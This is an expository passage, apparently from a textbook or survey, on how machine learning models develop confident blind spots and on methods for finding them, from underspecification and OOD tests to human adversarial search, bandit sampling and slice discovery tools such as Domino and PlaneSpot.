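A second model could reach the same 97.5% with an error rate of about 2.5% in every slice. A developer who compared only the overall scores would have no reason to prefer it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave differently on other data. In the cat and dog pictures, a rule based on colour and a rule based on nose shape would have scored equally well.

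To measure the effect, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also adapted 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The researchers tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on heavily corrupted versions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

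| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Broad pretraining made BiT far more accurate on corrupted pictures, but its results still depended partly on chance.

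Confidence can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies were calibrated almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly differently on a fifth type that was not in that data. Tests on the first four types would not have revealed this difference.

In underspecification, the training data don't determine the answer, and retrained copies of a model give different answers. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies differed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and on 51% of pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The deep ensembles described earlier depend on these differences. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, the data favoured the wrong answer, so several learning methods all produced the asthma rule, and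 retraining with another seed would presumably produce it again.

### Whether web-scale training closes the gaps

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures do much better on older tests of unfamiliar input, partly because their training data already contains similar input. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that the blur, noise and compression faults in a standard test set are already common in the LAION web dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that web-scale data creates an "illusion" of generalisation. In their experiments, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on a mix of photographs and renditions such as drawings. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

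They also found that replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%, while lowering accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

Li and colleagues offer stronger evidence that large models cope with really new input. They designed six artificial distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, such as covering a picture with patches of other pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The distortions lowered accuracy. One large model pretrained on LAION scored 99.8% on clean pictures and 24.6% on those covered with patches. Still, the best models matched the best person on three distortions and did clearly better on the other three. The two studies may conflict less than they seem, because Li and colleagues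 tested much larger models, and a patched photograph still shows parts of the original object, whereas a drawing replaces the object's texture entirely. The models and the people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures, so a model with a good average can still fail on a picture that a person finds easy.

Some gaps persist because people writing captions leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, as Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. For example, people rarely caption a photograph of a dog "there are no parrots". The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of LAION captions contain a negation that describes the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black". On questions whose answers depended on the word "not", CLIP models of several sizes scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Increasing the training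 set from 80 million to 2 billion pictures barely helped.

Asking for the missing information worked better. When the researchers told people to mention what was absent, 52 of 100 captions contained negations, compared with 2 under a standard instruction. They did not have the resources to train a large model on such captions. In a small trial with counting, extra training on data rich in counts raised a model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. Commercial models from 2024 did far better than CLIP. Five of the six tested scored above 90% on spatial relations, but the best score on negation was 64.7%. Their makers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether better data closed the spatial gap. Newer models may well have improved on negation too.

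Vision-language models also remain weak on rare things. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) describes a sharp drop in their performance on rare object categories, and *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that they recognize an emotion more accurately when its name is more common in written text. Web-scale training thus seems to close only the gaps that the web covers. The remaining gaps involve things people seldom photograph or write about, and they are harder to predict because few developers know what such a large dataset contains.

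### Whether "out of distribution" explains anything

Someone could object that attributing a model's failure to out-of-distribution (OOD) input explains very little. No two street scenes have the same light, traffic and pedestrians, so every scene is new in some respect. If any input can count as OOD, then this explanation only restates that the model failed.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* calls the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data ambiguous and says that building a test set of OOD images requires subjective choices. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey, reports that most researchers use the term for inputs whose label lies outside the known classes, while some also apply it to unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes. One proposed definition calls a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold.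 This definition is precise and useful for monitoring, but it makes it circular to say that a model fails because its inputs are OOD, since OOD then means that the model's accuracy is poor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) avoids this circularity by defining "out-of-distribution" (OOD) relative to the operational design domain, the conditions for which the maker has approved the system. Snow is then OOD for a car approved only for dry roads, however well the car handles it. This definition suits a safety case, but it misses gaps in the training data that fall within the approved conditions. A wheelchair user crossing an approved road on a clear day is within the domain even if the training data contain no wheelchairs.

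The objection is much weaker when the explanation identifies a particular gap, because it then leads to a prediction that could turn out false. If CLIP makes errors on drawings because its training data lacked them, adding drawings should reduce those errors far more than adding the same number of photographs, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it does. If a network relies on chest drains, it should do worse on patients without them. "The input was unusual" leads to no prediction this specific. Anyone who attributes a crash to a data gap should therefore specify what was missing and, ideally, show that the system behaves differently once the gap is filled.

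## Finding blind spots with human testers

Confidence scores don't reveal confident errors, so finding them requires comparing the model's answers with the true labels, which usually come from a person. Researchers call whoever supplies the true label an oracle. Each label takes time or money to get, so testers have to decide which inputs are worth checking.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) show how wasteful random checking can be. Their example is a program that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the program is right about 95% of pages of either kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the program misses one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would come across about 1,000 harmless pages the program had wrongly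 flagged.

People rarely discover these errors without looking for them. A bank learns of a missed card fraud when the customer complains, but an advertiser may never find out what appeared next to its advertisement. Active learning, a common way to reduce the number of labels needed, does little to find these errors because it often asks people to label the least confident predictions, which mainly reveals known unknowns.

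### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for pages that the program would misclassify. Other people judged whether each submitted page was an error. Workers received one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the program misclassified. The bonus rose with the program's confidence in its wrong answer, so an error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and an error at 75% earned less.

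The researchers settled on this rule after several designs failed. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the program's answer immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the program was wrong. Splitting the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error, let the system reject irrelevant submissions immediately.

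The researchers compared the game with a standard check, in which reviewers examined equal numbers of randomly chosen pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the pages that workers submitted in the game were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. The standard check was a fairly demanding comparison because it included far more low-confidence pages than a simple random sample would. Most of its errors were near misses, but in a quarter of the errors from the game, the program had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

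The percentages probably overstate how much labour was saved, because they don't count the pages that workers tried and discarded. Workers saw the program's answer for a page before deciding whether to submit it.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. They trained a new model on some of the errors from the game, and it classified the others fairly well, which would be unlikely if the errors were isolated. It did poorly on errors from the standard check, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses. Some of the pattern may come from the workers, since someone who finds a kind of page that pays has a reason to submit more like it.

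A person playing this game has to guess where the model is weak. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), Vandenhof made the guessing easier by deriving readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. Workers see a rule and try to think of a case that contradicts it. For example, most people who saw the rule "white animals are cats" would soon think of a white dog.

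### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people the simpler job of labeling inputs that an algorithm selects. The algorithm needs the model's answers and confidence scores but not its training data or internal workings, so a customer could use it on a purchased model.

The user first chooses a class for which false positives are costly, and gathers all the inputs that the model confidently assigned to it. In the cat and dog experiment described earlier, this class was "cat". The user also sets a budget, the number of labels the search may request. Each label has a utility:

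u = (1 if the model was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

Here cost is a number from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much cost matters. In the picture experiment, every label had a cost of 1 and γ was 0.2, so finding an error scored 0.8 and checking a correct prediction scored −0.2.

The algorithm then divides the inputs into groups, called partitions, with similar features and similar confidence scores. The model has probably applied the same rule throughout a partition, so if it gets one member wrong, it is more likely to get others wrong too. Each partition has a short description, such as the presence of certain image patches. The algorithm generates many candidate descriptions and scores them, favoring short ones that cover inputs similar to one another but different from the rest. It repeatedly adds the description that covers the most new inputs relative to its score, until every input belongs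 to a partition.

To decide which partition to sample from, the algorithm treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. The algorithm checks one input from each partition, and from then on chooses the partition with the highest score:

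score = average utility so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that partition. The square root is a bonus for partitions the search has rarely sampled. This simplified formula applies when the partitions are so large that a few checks barely change them.

Suppose there are three large partitions, containing white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The model calls all of them cats, so every check of a dog finds an error and every check of a cat finds none.

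| Checks so far | White chihuahuas | White cats | Brown dogs | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | Chihuahuas (tie) |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 2.47 | Brown dogs |
| 5 | 2.07 | 1.59 | 2.07 | Chihuahuas (tie) |
| 9 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.85 | White cats |

After the first three checks, the search alternates between the two kinds of dog. After nine checks, it has sampled four chihuahuas, four brown dogs and only one cat, and the bonus for cats has grown large enough that the search checks a second cat. The model labelled that cat correctly too, so the cats' score drops to 1.32 and the search returns to the dogs.

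Real partitions are finite, and finding an error removes it from the partition, so earlier results become a poorer guide to what remains. The full algorithm multiplies each earlier result by the number of inputs left now, divided by the number left just after that result. If a partition began with ten chihuahuas and the search has checked four, the first result has a weight of 6/9, or 0.67. In the actual experiment, the search sampled chihuahuas often at the start and stopped when none were left.

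The researchers tested the method on the pictures and on three collections of text. The partitions concentrated the errors. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors were spread, was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the same inputs at random among partitions of the same sizes. Given the same partitions, their bandit rule lost less utility than the alternatives on three of the four collections, but a standard bandit rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

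These results depend on a generous budget, equal to 20% of the confident predictions examined, and on features that can describe the blind spot. If errors depend on a fact that nobody recorded, such as the intensive care in the pneumonia data, the algorithm can't group those errors and has no advantage over blind search. It also can't discover a kind of failure that is absent from the collection it searches.

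### Counting errors or covering blind spots

Rewarding every error equally encourages a search to stay where errors are plentiful. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that this gives an incomplete picture of a model's weaknesses. The tenth nearly identical error counts as much as the first sign of a new blind spot, five errors bunched together count as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends, and an error on a rare input counts as much as one on a common kind of input.

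Their alternative rewards a set of discovered errors for how well it covers the inputs under examination:

U = Σ cₓ × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error)

The sum runs over all inputs x, and cₓ is the model's confidence on x. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. For example, a model might call three white chihuahuas and three brown dogs cats, each with 90% confidence, where similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Finding one chihuahua gives a utility of 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 2.79. Finding a second chihuahua raises it only to 2.88, whereas finding a brown dog instead would raise it to 5.04. Under Lakkaraju and colleagues' rule, the two finds would be worth the same.

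Computing the best set of inputs to check would require already knowing where the errors are. Bansal and Weld's algorithm instead estimates the probability that each unchecked input is an error, multiplies it by the coverage that the error would add, and checks the input with the highest product. It then uses the result to update its estimates for similar inputs. The table compares its coverage with that of the bandit and that of a search that was given the location of every error.

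| Collection | Gain over the bandit | Share of the informed search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Movie texts, subjective or objective | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Cat and dog pictures | 46.4% | 48.3% |

The gain over the bandit is less impressive than it looks, because the methods were scored on coverage and, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, the bandit was not designed to maximise coverage. Even checking the least confident predictions scored better than the bandit. The errors themselves are more persuasive. Bansal and Weld trained their image model without black cats, then looked for cats that it classified as dogs. The first five errors from the bandit were mostly similar tabby cats near a cage, while their method returned a more varied set. Since the tabbies weren't black, the bandit seems to have found a blind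 spot that nobody had created on purpose, and then kept sampling from it.

One weakness of the coverage formula is that it counts an input as covered when it resembles a discovered error, even if the model classifies that input correctly. Checks that find no error add nothing to the score, although they could show where a blind spot ends, which Bansal and Weld mention as future work. Similarity between images is also hard to measure. Bansal and Weld compared raw pixels, so two photographs of the same dog in different places could count as very different.

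### Finding hard pictures in an existing collection

Writing a sentence that fools a text classifier is easy, but producing a photograph that fools an image classifier is much harder. The CATS4ML challenge, which Google opened in 2021, avoided this problem by asking people to select pictures from Open Images, a large public collection. According to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021), anyone could take part, and participants looked for confident errors involving 24 labels. "Rare" pictures show something that may not have appeared in the model's training data. "Tricky" pictures have an odd angle or framing that misleads a model, though context makes the answer obvious to a person. A racing car photographed from an unusual angle through shimmering heat could be both.

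Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, used people's captions of pictures to locate likely errors. They began with a model trained on only three of six kinds of object. In their example, a model trained on zebras, birds and trains classified an aeroplane as a bird with 99.9% confidence. For each confident prediction, their method finds the most similar pictures twice, once by the model's internal features and once by the nouns in the captions. It treats a disagreement between the two results as a sign of error, as when the features match the aeroplane with birds but the captions match it with other aeroplanes. The method then adds the suspect pictures to the training data with correct labels, retrains the model and repeats the process.

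Han and colleagues report that this improved the model's predictions and also lowered its confidence on many of the remaining errors, turning them into known unknowns. The method examines every confident prediction, so it can find scattered errors that a search concentrated on a few partitions could miss. However, it requires people to describe every picture. The experiment used five existing captions for each picture, but a developer with new data would have to pay for captions.

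### Written hypotheses about failures

A list of known errors doesn't show which other inputs a model will get wrong. To help find them, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, asked people and a language model to explain errors in writing. In one example, a program that classifies text as positive or negative correctly labelled a message from someone who felt "sad". When "dejected" replaced "sad", it labelled the message positive with 94% confidence. A person or a language model then writes one hypothesis about the cause, such as the program's difficulty with less common words for unhappiness, and another about a different weakness that nobody has observed yet. The same person or language model writes a new labelled example for each hypothesis, and the researchers retrain the program on these examples.

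In a larger version of the study, *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2025), the researchers retrained BERT and the much larger Llama 2 7B on three tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the machine-generated hypotheses and examples, which amounted to 2% of the original training data. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the models on discovered errors with corrected labels. The table gives the average reduction in confident errors, calculated from the paper's counts.

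| Task | Corrected errors only | Hypotheses by people | Hypotheses by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 6.2% | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Is a film review positive? | 8.1% | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 9.6% | 2.6% | 18.8% |

Across all tests, the language model's examples reduced confident errors by 23.4%, compared with 21.7% for people's examples. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by no more than about one percentage point. People did best on the first task. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which the language model missed. On the last task, several participants misunderstood the instructions, and in one test their examples increased errors. The study with 168 people cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the language model.

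This is good evidence that a cheap language model can propose useful cases, but only for a narrow kind of failure. The researchers produced the errors by automatically swapping words or altering letters, and after retraining they counted errors on test texts altered in the same ways. The results are therefore better evidence about resistance to such changes than about blind spots in ordinary text. The researchers also didn't know the models' natural blind spots, so they inferred from the lower error counts that some had disappeared. A newer, stronger model than GPT-3.5 might well write better hypotheses.

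### Agents that can't tell two situations apart

All these methods look for wrong labels. A program that acts, such as one that drives a car, can also have blind spots, and developers often train such programs in simulators. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. An agent trained in it would confidently keep driving near an ambulance when it should pull over. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) adds that the car might lack the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car.

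More practice in the simulator can't fix this because the simulator lacks the distinguishing feature. Retraining the agent on real examples isn't enough either, because the same input would call for two different actions. If the agent learned to pull over for ambulances, it would also pull over for every large white car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a separate model to recognise when the agent should ask a person for help. They count a situation as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

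The training data come from a person who either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task. Both kinds of feedback are noisy. If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, the agent will receive about nine "acceptable" labels for every "unacceptable" one, and a majority vote would label the situation safe. Even ten acceptable labels in a row are weak evidence of safety, because ten such vehicles would include no ambulance 35% of the time. Demonstrations can have the opposite effect and make a safe action look like a mistake, since a person may brake where the agent would have changed lanes, even though both actions are safe.

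To combine the labels, the researchers used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for estimating the truth from unreliable answers. It first uses each situation's average label to estimate whether that situation is a blind spot. From these estimates, it calculates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe situations each receive an "unacceptable" label. It then uses those rates to revise its estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. With direct corrections, the researchers could also set the algorithm to assume that safe situations never receive an "unacceptable" label, so one such label is enough to establish a blind spot.

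A classifier then extends the results to situations the person never saw. This works only if blind spots are associated with something the agent can detect. For example, an agent that can't recognise ambulances might still learn to ask for help near vehicles of a certain size and colour.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple video games, using a program with access to the correct actions in place of the human. One was a version of FlappyBird, in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The agent learned to fly high, but in the altered game it had to fly low near copper pipes, which it couldn't tell from steel ones. The table shows the results when the program flagged only the more serious mistakes.

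| When the agent asked for help | Average reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| After learning from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| After learning from demonstrations, counting every difference as a possible error | −186 | 23% |
| After learning from demonstrations, with harmless differences removed | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections removed much of the loss with relatively few requests for help. Removing harmless differences from the demonstrations gave cleaner labels, but the agent then did worse than if it had never asked for help. An expert's demonstration avoids danger from the start, so it doesn't show the dangerous positions that the agent will reach by itself. For example, the expert was already flying low when it neared a copper pipe. The agent's earlier differences from the expert looked harmless, so the agent didn't ask for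 help and flew high into danger.

Recordings of careful drivers may have the same limitation, although the games are far too simple to show how large the effect would be on a road. Matheson described using the method to train and test autonomous cars as a next step. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues addressed another simplification, the assumption that the human always knows the right action. People have blind spots too and sometimes carry out the right action badly, so the researchers studied how to model the weaknesses of both the person and the agent and use these models to decide when one should hand control to the other.

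## Finding blind spots by grouping errors automatically

A developer with a labelled test set already knows which of the model's answers were wrong, but it is hard to see a pattern in what may be thousands of errors. Slice discovery algorithms look for such patterns by taking a trained model and labelled data from outside its training set, and returning groups of similar inputs on which the model does much worse than elsewhere. Unlike Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, which had to obtain each label as it went, slice discovery needs no further labels, although a person usually has to interpret the groups.

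A useful group must have a high error rate and members with something in common. A list of all the errors has an error rate of 100%, but the developer learns nothing new from it. Many of these algorithms count errors regardless of the model's confidence, so a group they find is a blind spot only if the model was also confident in its predictions for the group's members.

### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, divide the task into three steps: embedding the inputs, grouping them and describing the groups.

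An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have similar lists. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, the model described earlier that matches pictures with captions. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photo of a white dog lies near the words "white dog". CLIP would probably represent chest X-rays and brain recordings poorly, so the researchers trained their own equivalents on these data, paired with doctors' reports.

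The second step fits a mixture model, which treats every example as a member of one of 25 groups. Each group has a size, a centre and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of the model's predictions. Domino scores how well a group accounts for an example as

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

At first, nearly all the examples in a group share a label and a prediction, such as dogs that the model classified as cats. Domino then divides each example among the groups in proportion to its score for each, recalculates each group's properties from its members, and repeats both steps.

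The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. Suppose the model classifies a photo of a white dog as a cat, and the photo could join either of two equally large groups of dogs. Its embedding fits the first group 1,000 times better, but "cat" makes up 10% of the predictions in the first group and 90% in the second. With γ = 1, the second group's ninefold advantage on predictions is too small to outweigh the embedding, and the photo joins the dogs that the model mostly gets right. With γ = 10, the advantage becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the photo joins the other errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10, and advise lowering it if the groups seem incoherent.

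Many of the 25 groups contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino ranks the groups by how much their labels differ from their predictions, summed over the classes. With a two-class model, if 95% of a group's labels are "dog" but only 10% of its predictions are, the difference is 0.85 for each class, for a total of 1.7 out of a possible 2.

To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class. For a group of white dogs, subtracting the average dog embedding leaves roughly the part that represents whiteness. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases and returns the one that best matches the result. Like Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, Domino doesn't need access to the model's internal workings.

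### What shape a blind spot might have

Other methods make different assumptions about what a blind spot looks like. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which looks for clusters within one class at a time. It uses the tested model's own features, the numbers in the layer just before its final scores, instead of CLIP. The researchers argue that these features must at least partly distinguish any group with worse results, because the model's answer depends only on its features, and two groups with identical features would get identical results. The weaker group may still not form a distinct cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then filters out the spurious ones.

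GEORGE also retrains the model to do better on its worst cluster. Across four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst true subgroup by 22% on average. The same training with the true subgroup labels reduced it by 51%, so training with the imperfect clusters achieved less than half of that reduction.

Spotlight, from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, doesn't divide up the data. It searches the model's features for one round region with a high average loss, the training penalty described earlier. An example with features xᵢ gets the weight

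kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it smaller. The search adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without the minimum, it could shrink to the single worst example. For pictures, the researchers set it at 2% of the data. To find further regions, Spotlight reduces the losses it has already accounted for and searches again.

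Spotlight uses the loss, so confident errors count for more. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.9 at 60%. Spotlight's regions can also include several classes, whereas GEORGE can only split a class. In a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently labelled negative. In a program that predicted gender from faces, separate regions contained side views, young children and shadowed faces. D'Eon and colleagues, who were comparing GEORGE with their own method, judged that its clusters of the same faces had little in common beyond their label.

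*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed PlaneSpot, which compresses the model's features into a two-dimensional map because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, clusters the points, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors in 50 pictures (a score of 32) therefore ranks above one with 60 errors in 300 (a score of 12).

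| Method | Where it searches | Assumed form of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP embeddings, or an equivalent | An oval cloud with similar labels and similar predictions |
| GEORGE | The model's features, one class at a time | A separate cluster within a class |
| Spotlight | The model's features | A round region of high loss, above a minimum size |
| PlaneSpot | A two-dimensional map of the model's features | A compact cluster with similar confidence |

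### Planting known blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots, so researchers create some on purpose and count how many an algorithm finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. They made some kinds of example rare, gave others wrong labels, and paired some classes with a spurious cue. Their algorithm, Domino, found the planted blind spot in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the blind spot's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the kind of blind spot.

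Much of Domino's advantage came from the embedding. On photographs, CLIP and another broadly pretrained model worked better than the tested model's own features, which GEORGE and Spotlight normally use. With the same embeddings, Domino's grouping step was about twice as precise as GEORGE's on rare and mislabelled slices. But for spurious cues, sorting the pictures by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model, presumably because a model that follows a spurious cue makes most of its errors on the planted slice.

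So that they would know every blind spot in their tests, Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 models to detect whether a square was present. They gave each model one to three blind spots, creating each one by mislabelling every training picture that had a particular combination of features. The models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. The researchers counted a blind spot as found if the algorithm returned groups of pictures that each lay at least 80% inside it and together covered at least 80% of it.

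The researchers repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table shows the average share of planted blind spots that each method found. Barlow is an older method based on decision trees.

| Method | Generated shapes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
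| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs, and the best found fewer than half the blind spots. Domino overtook Spotlight there, partly because CLIP learned from similar photographs. The researchers did not test GEORGE, and PlaneSpot is their own method. They also tuned each method's settings on 20 models with known blind spots, which a developer with a real model can't do.

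All the methods found a smaller share of a model's blind spots when it had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most also did worse on narrower blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than on broader ones, such as "zebras". Both results are discouraging for driving, where a model may have many narrow weaknesses. Mislabelling is an artificial way to create a blind spot, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural ones are equally easy to find.

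### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of pictures is useful only if it helps somebody work out what is wrong with the model. If a car company wrongly concludes that its detector misses stop signs in snow, it may spend money collecting snowy pictures and leave the real fault unfixed. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these groups, called slices, lead people to correct conclusions.

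In one study, researchers trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five objects to examine, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Two grouping methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, each supplied 20 groups of pictures, and another 20 groups contained errors picked at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 pictures and described where they thought the model did badly. Three students saw each group, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

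The researchers then looked for new pictures that matched each description. They found enough to check 136 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

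Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino did best, although PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots in COCO photographs. Success in planted tests may therefore not predict how much a method helps people. But with only 15 students and two algorithms, the study can't show which method is better.

The students found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, but a clear theme did not make a hypothesis more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched a student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% across all the algorithms' slices. Plumb and colleagues point out that if a model recognises 90% of zebras with people, an algorithm that returns only the other 10% makes the model seem to fail on all of them. The students also interpreted the same pictures differently. All three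 agreed on only 25% of the algorithms' slices and gave three different explanations for 30%. A developer should therefore test any hypothesis on new pictures before acting on it.

A person can also help while the algorithm is still forming the groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose errors for an annotator, who judged whether they belonged to the same slice. On several slices of toxic online comments, the method achieved competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available slice membership labels.

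### Naming the slices first

Domino finds a group and then looks for words to describe it, while some newer methods start with the words. *HiBug2* (2025) generates descriptive tags for the pictures and then searches combinations of tags for high error rates. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025), safety experts choose the features, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour, from a car's operational design domain. CLIP tags each picture, and a search program looks for combinations of up to two features on which the model performs poorly.

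CLIP makes mistakes, which blur the difference between groups. Let a be the model's error rate on pictures that CLIP tagged with a feature, and b its error rate on the rest. If a share p of the tagged pictures really have the feature, and a share q of the rest really lack it, the corrected error rate for the feature is

(q × a − (1 − p) × b) / (p + q − 1)

With a = 30%, b = 10%, p = 60% and q = 95%, the corrected rate is about 45%. The researchers estimate p and q by having people check 60 pictures per tag. The formula assumes that the tested model does as well on pictures that CLIP tagged incorrectly as on those it tagged correctly, but their experiments showed that this isn't always true.

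Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on a program that was supposed to recognise people in portraits but often responded to their hats. For women wearing hats, CLIP's tags gave an estimated error rate of 38%. The correction raised it to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%. For people with hats and no beards, the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, well above the true rate of 51%. The researchers argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it. They then applied the method to pedestrian detectors trained on driving data. The method describes its slices clearly, so a developer knows what data to collect, but it can't find a weakness related to a feature that the experts left out.

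A language model can suggest features that the experts didn't list. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, uses one to propose situations in which an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the test pictures fits each proposal. The method keeps a proposal only if errors become more common as the fit gets closer. This check supported the proposal that the detectors confuse trucks with similar-looking dumpsters, but not the proposal that they fail on very distant cars.

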